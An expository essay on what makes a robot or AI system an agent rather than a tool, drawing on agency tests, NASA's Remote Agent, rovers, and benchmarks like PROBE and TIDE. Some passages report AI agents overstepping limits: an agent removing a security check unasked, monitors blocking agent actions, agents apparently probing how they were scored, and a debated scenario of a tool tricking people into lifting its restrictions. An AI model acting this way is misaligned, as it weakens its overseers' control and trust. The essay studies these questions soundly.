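A tool performs a specific and often very limited function. *Introduction to AI Robotics* (Murphy, 2019) describes industrial robots that repeat fast, accurate movements in a fixed workspace. Each part arrives in the correct position, so the robot doesn't need to sense it. *A Brief History of AI Robotics*, a set of slides for the book, gives a welding robot as its example of a tool and a robot vacuum cleaner as its example of an agent. Designers of an agent concentrate on how it will sense its surroundings, make plans and adapt to new situations,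 though these are often similar to ones it already handles. Murphy also describes a third type, the joint cognitive system. Her example is a car with a self-driving mode that a person turns on and off, and she compares such robots to service animals and sheepdogs.

These designs differ in who or what handles the unexpected. In the welding shop, engineers try to prevent surprises, and if a part arrives crooked, a person has to notice and stop the line. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner expects it to get round a shoe on the carpet without help. In the car, the driver and the software share the work, and a driver who has stopped paying attention may take over too late. Murphy sees a move towards team designs for all applications, because every robot has a person somewhere in the system.

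If engineers designed the delivery robot as a tool, somebody would have to check that the bridge was open before sending it out. If they designed it as an agent, it would have to find another way across. If they designed it as a member of a team, it could send the pharmacist a picture of the barrier and ask what to do. But these are only design assumptions, and a robot designed as an agent may still get stuck at the bridge.

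### Tests of agency

Other researchers have proposed tests for whether something is an agent, regardless of what its makers intended. The tests give different results for a thermostat, a robot vacuum cleaner, and a planetary rover that finds its own way around obstacles to a rock people have chosen. Enactive theorists, who hold that an agent must have needs, would exclude all three.

*Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) sets the easiest test to pass. It defines an autonomous agent as a system that senses and acts on its environment over time, pursuing its own agenda and affecting what it will sense later. A payroll program fails because its output doesn't normally affect its later input, and because it runs once and then waits for someone to call it again. A thermostat passes, since turning on the heating changes the temperature it measures next. Franklin and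 Graesser accepted this odd result as a risk of offering any definition. The vacuum cleaner and the rover pass too. The agenda requirement is easy to meet because goals that a designer built in count as the system's own.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) sets out Dennett's three ways of describing a system: by its physical properties, by what its designers built it to do, or by its beliefs and desires. Dennett calls the third the intentional stance, and he thinks we should treat a system as an agent if this kind of description is useful for predicting it. Saying that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees adds little for anyone who knows how thermostats work. It is more useful to say that a vacuum cleaner is trying to get back to its charger, because this suggests that the machine will look for another way if someone shuts a door. The stance is most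 useful for the rover, because an engineer who knows its destination can predict roughly where it will end up without knowing every turn it will make.

Preston considers it merely convenient to describe computers in psychological words. *What are Computers (if they're not Thinking Things)?* argues that these words come as a set, so we can't seriously say that something expects an event unless we can at least ask whether it hopes for the event or fears it. Preston adds that people apply such words even to dolls.

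Preston is right that a description can be convenient without being true, but the doll is a poor comparison. Talking about the rover's destination lets us predict where it will be tomorrow, because the rover corrects its course when it has to go round a boulder, whereas talking about a doll's wishes doesn't help us predict anything. Dung similarly argues in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that simple goal-directedness consists of objective patterns in behaviour that the intentional stance helps us to see. Preston could accept that the pattern is real and still deny that the rover wants anything.

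*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test, under which an agent is a system that would change how it acts if its actions affected the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe reduces the flow of water effectively, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse on ice between two squares. The mouse goes the way it chooses with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

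*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.

If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four. The two chances swap, so the mouse should set off away from the cheese. A mouse that learned about the change and switched direction would pass the test.

Kenton and colleagues don't count a thermostat alone as an agent, because it would not adapt if its actions had a different effect. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold, making the room colder. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so the researchers count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

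Whether the vacuum cleaner passes the test depends on the model. Suppose a repairer reverses the connections to its motors, so that every command to turn left turns it right. A model that turns left after each bump will keep giving the same command and fail. A model that compares its commands with its actual movements and corrects the difference will pass, at least for this change. Similarly, a rover passes the test for loose sand if it detects that its wheels are slipping and changes how it drives.

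A thermostat with an extra circuit that reversed its signals when it detected a cooler would also pass the causal test for that change, although the circuit would be very simple. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on this test but also requires the system to be able to represent how actions relate to outcomes. This would exclude the thermostat, but probably not a rover that predicts where each path will take it.

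Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that having a goal requires a certain kind of history of learning or selection. He starts from Dretske's view that an agent must have learned to respond to its surroundings, as a bird learns to peck at red pellets because they taste good. Butlin thinks this isn't enough, because a program that has learned to label photographs of pandas meets Dretske's conditions but pursues no goal. In his view, an agent must also produce some outputs because they make later success possible.

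Butlin's example of a machine that does this is a program that learned to play Atari video games. It learned by reinforcement, which means that it received a numerical reward, in this case the change in the game score, after each action. The program estimates the value *Q*(*s*, *a*) of taking action *a* in state *s*. After each action, it adjusts that estimate in the direction of

*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

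where *R* is the reward just received, γ is a number that discounts later rewards, and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is what the program expects to gain from its most promising next action. Suppose a move scores nothing but leads to a state where the best action has an estimated value of 10. If γ is 0.9 and the program valued the move at 2, the result is 0 + 9 − 2 = 7, so the program raises its estimate. In this way it learns to make moves that score nothing themselves but lead to points later.

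A thermostat fails Dretske's requirement because it has no history of learning which actions lead to later success. Most vacuum cleaners that learn a floor plan would probably fail too, because learning where the walls are doesn't teach them which actions lead to success. Even a rover that planned long journeys would fail if it relied entirely on maps and rules that engineers had written. Dennett criticised the requirement on similar grounds, asking why learning should make a system an agent when evolution or design could establish the same connections. Butlin accepts the requirement, partly because plants and thermostats would count as agents without it, but he admits that there is more to say in its defence.

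The causal test and Butlin's test also give different results for trained programs. Engineers often stop a program's learning when training ends. Butlin counts the Atari player as an agent because of how it learned. Kenton and colleagues would generally not count the trained program on its own, because it can no longer adapt if its actions start to have different effects.

Dung avoids a single yes-or-no test by rating systems on five dimensions:

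- Goal-directedness is the tendency to seek or maintain certain states when circumstances change.
- Autonomy is the ability to start acting without someone's prompting and, at higher levels, to rely on learning more than on built-in knowledge.
- Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without a person acting as intermediary.
- Planning is the ability to make decisions that depend on one another in pursuit of a later goal.
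- Intentionality is the ability to act for reasons, which Dung thinks may require reflecting on those reasons.

On Dung's account, a thermostat has a little goal-directedness and efficacy but no planning. A vacuum cleaner that starts on a schedule and learns the layout of a flat has somewhat more autonomy. A rover can do far more, but people who supervise it and correct its mistakes limit its efficacy. Dung also counts planning only if the system has learned which actions are useful for reaching later goals, so a rover with a hand-written planner would not count as planning. None of the three machines reflects on its reasons. Dung leaves open whether an agent must be conscious.

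### Remote Agent

In May 1999, NASA gave a program called Remote Agent control of Deep Space 1, a spacecraft millions of miles from Earth. Controllers normally sent a spacecraft a detailed list of commands, each with a time. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, explain that they instead gave Remote Agent goals to achieve within a certain period, because people on the ground didn't know the exact conditions on board. It worked as follows:

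1. A mission manager selected goals for the next period from a long-range profile of the mission, and combined them with the state in which the spacecraft was likely to be.
2. A planner turned the goals into a schedule, using rules about what the spacecraft could do.
3. An executive broke the scheduled activities down into commands, sent them, and monitored progress.
4. A diagnosis program called Livingstone worked out the state of the spacecraft from the commands and the readings that followed. If something had failed, it could recommend a repair.
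5. If the executive could neither carry out nor repair the plan, it tried to put the spacecraft into a safe state and asked for a new plan.

Engineers tested the program with four simulated faults, which appeared real to it. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), a press release from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes its responses:

- The camera appeared to be stuck on, so Remote Agent made a new plan that allowed for the power it was using.
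- An electronics unit appeared to have failed, and Remote Agent reactivated it.
- A sensor gave a false reading. Remote Agent correctly concluded that the sensor had failed, and not the device it was monitoring.
- A thruster appeared to be stuck off, so Remote Agent switched to a different set of thrusters.

These responses meet the causal test for the faults involved, because the program acted differently when commands to a thruster stopped having their usual effect. Remote Agent would probably fail Butlin's test, because it relied on models that people had written. It also looked for new ways to achieve the goals it had, whereas the mine-clearing vehicle added goals as it went.

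However, the engineers had chosen and rehearsed these faults, and had tested Livingstone in hundreds of the most likely failure situations. The simulated faults are therefore better evidence that Remote Agent could diagnose familiar kinds of failure than that it could handle an unforeseen obstacle.

When the planner began its first plan in space, engineers saw its search take a different course than it had on the ground. They later found that the file of asteroids to photograph was different from the one they had used in testing. The planner had solved a problem that the engineers had unknowingly given it, though the problem was of a familiar kind.

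The next surprise, which stopped the experiment, came at about seven in the morning on 18 May, when the team realised that Remote Agent had not turned off the ion engine as expected. Two parts of the executive were running at the same time, and each was waiting for a signal from the other, which is called a deadlock. It could happen only if one part reached a certain step before the other. According to JPL, it had never happened in about 3,000 runs on Earth.

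People on the team resolved the deadlock. They used low-level commands to get more information, stopped the experiment, and found a missing safeguard in the code that afternoon. They wrote a correction, but the managers of Deep Space 1 decided not to send it because there had been too little time to test it. Instead, the team spent the night preparing a new six-hour test and a procedure to follow if the deadlock recurred. Remote Agent completed the test on 21 May, including the last three simulated faults, and the team declared that it had met all its objectives.

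JPL's press release gives Remote Agent more credit than Nayak and colleagues do. It says the program supplied all the clues and a list of possible reasons for the bug, while in their account people gathered the information and found the cause. Even if the program supplied the list, it did not free itself. Its models described the spacecraft's equipment, but the fault was in the program that used those models.

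### Mars rovers and household robots

NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, makes many of its own driving decisions. People on Earth decide where it should go and usually give it a series of points to pass through. Its navigation software examines images as it drives and picks a route around rocks between those points. In December 2025, engineers had a generative AI model choose the points for two drives, and checked the commands in simulation before sending them to Mars. The model ran on Earth, so it did some of the human planners' work but gave the rover no more decisions to make.

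General-purpose household robots have less reliable software but a wider range of tasks. In April 2025, the American company Physical Intelligence presented π0.5, a model that controls wheeled robots with arms. When told to clean a kitchen it had never seen in training, the model could choose a smaller task, such as picking up a plate, and then generate the movements. The company acknowledged that the model still made mistakes. As with Perseverance, people chose the overall goal and left the robot to work out some of the steps.

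### Whose intention it is

In a column republished by NHPR, Noë claims that a self-driving car's intention to avoid an obstacle is really its makers' intention. This is plausible for the general intention to avoid obstacles. The makers wanted the car to avoid them, and it does so because of how they built it.

The claim that a self-driving car's goals are just its makers' intentions is less plausible for a particular manoeuvre. Suppose the car steers left around a mattress in the road. Its makers intended it to avoid things in the road but had no intention about this mattress. The car's internal state, which represents the mattress and a clear lane to the left, explains why it steered left and not right. If the car mistakes a plastic bag for a rock and brakes hard, it is trying to avoid something its makers would not have wanted it to avoid. Its goal at that moment can't be identical to their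 intention, although they may well be to blame for the mistake.

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa defends a more careful version of Noë's claim. She accepts that a machine may set its own goals, but only as sub-goals that serve its designers' purposes. Her example is a mental health monitoring program that overestimates the risk of self-harm when the evidence is unclear. The program's workings explain how it reaches this estimate, but to explain why it overestimates the risk, we also need to refer to the designers' aim of encouraging people to seek help.

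Popa concludes only that such systems are not moral agents, which leaves open whether they have some other kind of agency. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) go further, arguing that current systems lack genuine agency, partly because they work within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. By this standard, the car that steers round the mattress is not an agent, however well it chooses its route.

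### How a robot can be both

A sheepdog is a tool in the sense that a farmer uses it to bring in the flock. It is also an agent, because it watches the sheep and changes direction when one breaks away. A robot can be both too, since "tool" describes how something is used and "agent" describes how its behaviour is organised. Kenton and colleagues note that even people may be highly agentic in some contexts and open to manipulation like tools in others.

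Franklin and Graesser distinguish two common uses of the word "agent": someone who acts, and someone who acts for another person with permission. An estate agent is an agent in both senses. Acting for someone requires acting, so the delivery robot could serve the pharmacist's purposes and still be an agent.

Credit can be divided in the same way. The pharmacist deserves credit for getting medicine to a patient who needed it, and the robot might deserve credit for finding the ferry. Preston would reject this because he denies that the robot performs any activity it could get credit for. But that denial depends on his argument about replacing human activities, and doesn't follow just from the fact that people use the robot.

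Abel and colleagues explain why both descriptions seem right in a more radical way, arguing that whether a system is an agent depends on a reference frame. This frame includes decisions about where the system ends, what counts as causing its actions, which goals are meaningful, and what counts as adapting. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we may treat as part of the person or as part of their surroundings. Similarly, we can treat the robot as part of a system that includes the pharmacist, or consider it alone.

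*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. The objection is fair if every frame is equally good, and Abel and colleagues do call the choices arbitrary. But even if we are free to choose the frame, once we consider the robot alone and ask whether it changes its route when a bridge closes, the answer depends on the robot.

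### Whether tools turn into agents

In 2012, people concerned about the dangers of advanced AI debated whether building it as a tool would be safer. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested a program like an online map, which shows a route and leaves the user to decide whether to take it. Critics replied that a powerful enough planner might find that the best plan for almost any goal was to let the planner carry it out, so a tool would tend to recommend being turned into an agent.

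Others doubted that the tool would deceive anyone. If someone asked it how to cure cancer, it might openly recommend that people remove its restrictions, but a plan to trick them into it would be a roundabout way of curing cancer. Some also thought that a program able to plan its own conversion into an agent would already be one.

An online map that recommends letting it drive the car can't drive until someone connects it to the steering. The argument that tools become agents is therefore stronger as a prediction about people. If a program's advice is usually good, its users have a reason to stop checking each step and let it act directly, and each small increase in its autonomy may seem sensible at the time.

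### What follows about responsibility

A robot can be an agent without being responsible for what it does. According to *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, a moral agent must be free and must know the difference between right and wrong, which requires concepts such as "bad" and "permissible". A rover can pass the causal test without these concepts. A dog is also an agent, but when it bites a visitor, people ask whether its owner should have kept it on a lead.

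A robot's agency also does not relieve people of responsibility. Popa holds the designers and programmers responsible for the mental health program's failures, and possibly the medical staff who judged it suitable for a particular patient. As a precaution, Remote Agent's engineers arranged for a single command to disable the program completely, and they kept that option while it was flying the spacecraft.

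A robot's agency affects what people should be responsible for. The owner of a welding robot can check its movements in advance, but nobody can list every route that a delivery robot might take. Its makers therefore need to test how it chooses routes, and its users need to know where it is unsafe to send it. If a pharmacist's delivery robot avoided a closed bridge by taking a crowded footbridge and knocked over a child, its choice of route would help to explain the accident. But that choice would not excuse the company if it had never tested the robot among pedestrians, or the pharmacist if they had ignored a warning to keep it off footpaths.

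## What current AI agents do with problems nobody gave them

Most AI agents now in use are language models that read documents, write code and operate software for people who give them tasks. The emails, calendars and programs they read sometimes contain problems that nobody has noticed, and researchers have begun to test whether agents find them.

### One hidden problem among 80 documents

In *Beyond Reactivity*, Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025) introduced PROBE, a test with 1,000 cases. Each case is about an imaginary office worker. A language model invented the worker's colleagues and priorities from a real LinkedIn profile. The model taking the test receives a description of the worker and about 80 emails, calendar entries and other documents. A few of the documents reveal a problem, and the rest are about ordinary office business.

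In one case, a manager at an accounting firm needs a data file for a report that a committee will review on Monday. The supplier sent the file in the wrong format, and the IT department has not responded in three days to the manager's request to convert it. The evidence is spread over several documents.

The model has to return four things:

1. The documents that reveal the problem.
2. A description of the problem.
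3. One action from a list of about 25, such as escalating a support request or cancelling a meeting. Only one of them counts as correct.
4. The details needed to carry out the action, such as whom to write to and what to say.

Another language model marks the description, which gets no marks unless it correctly states who is held up, who is responsible, which task is affected and why. If only a lesser detail is wrong, such as the deadline, the description gets half marks. An action gets no marks if it is the wrong one or lacks critical details, and half marks if most of the critical details are there. In a check on 100 answers, the marking agreed with people's judgments 81% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 85% of the time.

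| Model | Finding the documents | Describing the problem | Acting on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.05 |

The best score for acting was 0.40, which Pasternak and colleagues report as 40% success. Because the score is an average that includes half marks, the best models got at most 40% of cases completely right.

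The mistakes give some support to the view that recognising a problem is harder than solving it. When GPT-5 described a problem wrongly, it got the cause wrong 72% of the time and the people involved 61% of the time. When models described a problem correctly but failed to act on it properly, they had chosen the wrong action only about a tenth of the time. More often, they left out a detail, such as a date, or got it wrong.

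Three people with degrees in mathematics or computer science tried 25 cases each. The full cases were too long for them, so the researchers removed the irrelevant documents and summarised the rest, which cut each case to about a hundredth of its length. The three people averaged 0.71 for describing the problem and 0.67 for acting on it, though one of them scored only 0.46 for describing it. These scores show that most of the problems make sense to a person who sees the right documents. They don't show that people are better at finding problems, because the researchers had already picked out the relevant documents.

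The models in the table read all the documents at once. Pasternak and colleagues also tried three common agent designs in which a model finds documents with search tools. They built these agents on GPT-5 mini, which does nearly as well as GPT-5 when it reads everything. With search tools, it scored between 0.05 and 0.11 for acting. Search tools are most useful to someone who knows what to search for, and these agents didn't know what was wrong. A robot in a street is in a similar position, because it can't examine everything it passes in case it is relevant.

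GPT-5 also did better on cases written by a model from its own family, succeeding on 52% of a set by GPT-4.1 but only 26% of a set by Claude Sonnet 4. The full test mixes cases written by several models to reduce this effect. The difference still suggests that a model can sometimes spot a planted problem by the way it is written, which wouldn't help it with a real one.

The most important limit for the question of direction is that people told the models to look for a problem. Every case contains exactly one problem, and the model has to report one. It never has to decide whether anything is wrong or whether to interrupt other work. The delivery robot would be in the same position if the pharmacist sent it to find the one thing wrong in a particular street and choose a remedy from a list.

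PROBE therefore tests an ability like that of the nurse who realised why her patient had stopped ordering lunch. A model that works out why a report will be late deserves similar credit, but both it and the nurse were told to look for problems, unlike the woman who smells gas on her way to the shops. Pasternak and colleagues accept that the question of when an agent should act remains unsolved.

### Several problems at once

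*TIDE* (2026), from the South Korean university KAIST, extends PROBE's method to 30 imaginary workspaces with four to six problems each, which is more realistic than one problem per workspace. It also uses 20 snapshots of real open-source software projects, each with 2 to 41 known bugs. The bugs are better evidence than the invented office problems because real users ran into and reported them, and programmers later fixed them.

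TIDE is also the name of the method that the researchers propose. It works as follows:

1. A language model studies problems that people have already solved and turns each into a template, a short description of a type of problem and the signs that reveal it.
2. The model reads the documents or code, together with the templates, and reports a few problems with a proposed remedy for each.
3. The model reads everything again, this time with a list of what it has already found, and looks for something new.
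4. It repeats this step up to a fixed number of times, and stops early if it finds nothing more.

GPT-5 mini earned 48% of the available marks for identifying workspace problems when it had to report them all in one attempt, and 68% with TIDE. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 43% to 70%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 14% to 36%. Some of the scores may be low because workspaces that were too long for a model to read counted as unanswered. All four models did much worse on software. The best of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, earned 22% for identifying bugs and 24% for repairing them, even with TIDE.

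In one workspace, a program for tracking volunteers had counted some of them twice, and senior managers were about to see the inflated figures. The supplier had a correction ready but was waiting for security staff to approve it. When given a single attempt, the model reported only an unrelated delay in purchasing. With TIDE, it found the double counting in the third round and proposed telling the right manager.

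Using more agents did not work as well as these repeated rounds. Ten copies of GPT-5 mini working separately scored 27% for identifying the workspace problems, less than a single copy scored, because they kept finding the same obvious ones. Telling the copies to look for problems the others might miss raised the score to 34%. Knowing what has already been found seems to help more than being told to look harder.

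The templates made little difference in the workspaces. In software, the model's score stayed at about 11% with extra rounds alone but rose to 17% with extra rounds and templates. Much of the improvement in finding bugs therefore came from the templates' information about what earlier bugs had looked like.

One of the bugs was in a function that should have let users choose a scoring method by name or supply their own. The code handled only names, so it crashed when someone supplied a method. The template that helped the model find this bug came from a different project and didn't mention scoring. It described code that sets a value under some conditions and then fails when none of them holds. A sceptic could say that the template still directed the model to the bug, just as a rule about gas would direct the robot to a leak. But a programmer who has seen one such bug will also find the next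 one more easily, and we don't usually say that somebody directed her to it.

Neither test penalises false alarms much. PROBE has no cases in which nothing is wrong, and *TIDE*'s main scores ignore reported problems that don't match a known one, so a model could report five real problems and fifty imaginary ones without losing marks. *TIDE* measures false alarms separately for GPT-5 mini, and finds that templates reduced them. False alarms matter a lot in practice, because people would soon ignore a robot that called the fire service about every odd smell.

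*TIDE* instructs the model to find a problem in the workspaces "without prior prompting", but that instruction is itself a prompt. As with PROBE, people asked the models to look for problems without telling them what the problems were. Companies have since released more capable models than any in these two tests, so the scores don't show the limit of what agents can now find.

### Questions with a missing fact

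Researchers can also test recognition by leaving out information needed to answer a question. Suppose someone asks how many loaves a bakery sold in two days, but says only that it sold 40 on the first day. The solver has to notice, without being told, that the question can't be answered. Many of the unsolvable mathematics problems that Xiros and colleagues gave to language models lacked necessary information in this way.

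Warning those models mainly changed the internal signal for how they would treat such a problem, so telling a model to look for problems may matter. If the same is true of office work, a model that finds a hidden problem when PROBE's instructions ask for one might pass over it when writing a routine summary of the same documents.

A missing fact is an unforeseen obstacle rather than an unassigned problem, because the model needs the fact to do what the user asked. A closed bridge stops a robot even if the robot doesn't understand what the barrier is, but a language model that lacks a fact can still write down a number in its place.

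### What agents do unasked

An agent may take an action nobody requested while still working on the problem it was given. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to make her website faster, and it removes a security check that was slowing the site down. She didn't request the removal, but the agent did it to solve her problem. If the agent noticed that customers' addresses were visible to everyone and hid them, it would be solving a problem she hadn't given it.

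Companies that monitor their own agents have published figures on unwanted actions. According to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* in The Business Times, about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering on the main internal platform of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. A monitoring system checks each action before the agent carries it out. In August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 20,000 in the month. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that a second system reviews agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to people. OpenAI has also said it will regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI, and it disclosed six in September.

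These figures don't measure how often agents take up problems nobody gave them, because the monitoring is designed to catch harm. An agent may trigger a block by doing its assigned work in a risky way, and an agent that fixed an unrelated bug without being asked might break no rule and trigger nothing.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents in a test had pursued an aim nobody had given them, apparently to learn how they were being scored. Someone who holds the information-processing view could call this a subgoal, like the General Problem Solver's trip to the airport, adopted because it would help with the test. But the people running the test had neither asked for it nor wanted it. The case also differs from that of the leaking pipe, which has no bearing on how well the robot does its job.

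### Who chooses the problems in AI research

Researchers have to decide what to study, so research should be a good place to look for machines that choose their own problems. AI companies now use agents heavily in their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research agents worked the equivalent of 3.1 days for every day a person worked. The company also announced that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

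OpenAI writes that "people still set our research priorities" and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Fortune (2026) notes that the company was careful to stress this, and public concern about the control of AI gives it an obvious reason to do so. But OpenAI also published some evidence. It sorted what its agents wrote into six kinds of research activity, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. All six had grown since January, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the total.

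This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because planning doesn't take many words. A decision about which question to study may fit in a sentence, while the code for the experiment runs to thousands of lines. An agent that suggested three experiments in a short message could greatly influence a project and hardly show up in these figures.

In OpenAI's data on individual tasks, agents successfully completed some tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, but in over half of these, someone intervened at least once after setting the task.

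Anthropic's figures sound more dramatic. It announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the same work as driven by Claude. Both verbs suggest that Claude decides where the research goes. But the word "leads" comes from a scale by Epoch AI, a nonprofit organisation that studies trends in AI, and has a narrower meaning there. As Mint explains, the upper levels are:

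- AL3: AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- AL4, or "leads": AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- AL5: AI identifies a problem, determines what needs to be done, develops and tests a solution and puts it into use, all without a person.

At AL4, a person still supplies the problem. AL5 would include Cox's three tasks of recognising a problem, explaining it and formulating a goal. Anthropic says Claude hasn't reached AL5 in any part of the work it measured. The Decoder reports that the company expects AI to continue making research more efficient while people keep control of its direction.

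A high-level prompt can still leave an AI agent with problems to find. If a researcher asks Claude to find out why training runs keep failing, Claude has to discover what is wrong, much as the art students had to discover what to draw. But the researcher has already recognised that the failures need attention.

The situation is similar in mathematics, at least for AlphaEvolve, because people chose its task. But all of this is evidence about how people use AI, and a company that never lets its agents choose a research question won't find out whether they would choose well.

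Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, came closer to testing this by giving agents a question and leaving nearly everything else to them. They took the questions from two papers that were still unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a table of data differs from the kind of data a model was trained on. The papers' human authors stated the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

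Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 each had to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. They had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and powerful computers for experiments. The human authors reviewed the two papers and rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. Knowing that an AI had written the papers, or having already found their own answers, might have made them harsher. Two papers are a very small sample, but Kirgis and colleagues got similar results when they repeated one of the experiments with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

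The agents were given questions and had to decide for themselves which ideas to pursue. They started well, and both reviewers said the agents' first hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own early ideas. But the agents soon gave up their most ambitious ideas after small, inconclusive tests. The agent studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. It behaved like the art students who quickly arranged a few objects and spent the rest of the hour drawing them.

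### How the evidence fits the three cases

When Claude "leads" work at Anthropic, a person sets the goal and Claude works out most of the steps. OpenAI's research intern and AlphaEvolve work the same way. There is plenty of evidence that current agents can do this, although OpenAI's agents often need help on longer tasks.

There is good evidence that current agents can overcome obstacles that stop their work. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested often ran into unplanned technical trouble. In one case, four rented computers crashed repeatedly because a system directory was missing, and the agent found the cause and fixed it. The agents overcame every such obstacle except a bug in the software that ran them, which people had to repair. Remote Agent had a similar limitation on Deep Space 1, where it could deal with faults in the spacecraft but not with the deadlock in its own program.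 Of the eleven colleagues who had predicted how Kirgis's agents would cope with technical trouble, nine expected errors that the agents could never resolve. OpenAI likewise reports that fewer researchers are coming to the sessions that several of its teams hold to help with failing experiments.

The agents did much worse when their approach was failing but nothing had crashed. Each could have its paper reviewed by a separate copy of the model that saw nothing else. In fifteen rounds of review, the copies never recommended acceptance. They raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, such as that an agent had chosen its examples by hand. The agents added caveats and claimed less instead of starting again with a better design, though both finished with more than half of their money unspent.

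So the agents knew their work was inadequate, but they didn't treat that as a reason to change course. Kirgis and colleagues think this was partly because the reviews listed the most serious faults beside many trivial ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. The agents failed to tell what mattered, and Dennett thought that telling what matters was the hard part of intelligence. The Soar robot fails similarly when it drives into a ditch without reaching an impasse. A model can also fail in this way when a question is missing a fact.

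There is much less evidence on the leaking pipe. PROBE and *TIDE* show that models can sometimes recognise a problem that nobody has described to them, work out its cause and choose a suitable response. A robot would need these abilities to deal with the leak, but it would also have to notice the gas while doing something else and decide that it was worth stopping for.

A closer test would give an agent an ordinary job, such as arranging a meeting, and put evidence of an unrelated danger among the documents it has to read. Nobody would tell the agent to look for problems. Some cases would contain no danger, so an agent that always raised the alarm would do badly. The researchers would also need to vary the danger, because an agent that reported only the kinds it had been trained to report would still be following its designers' directions.
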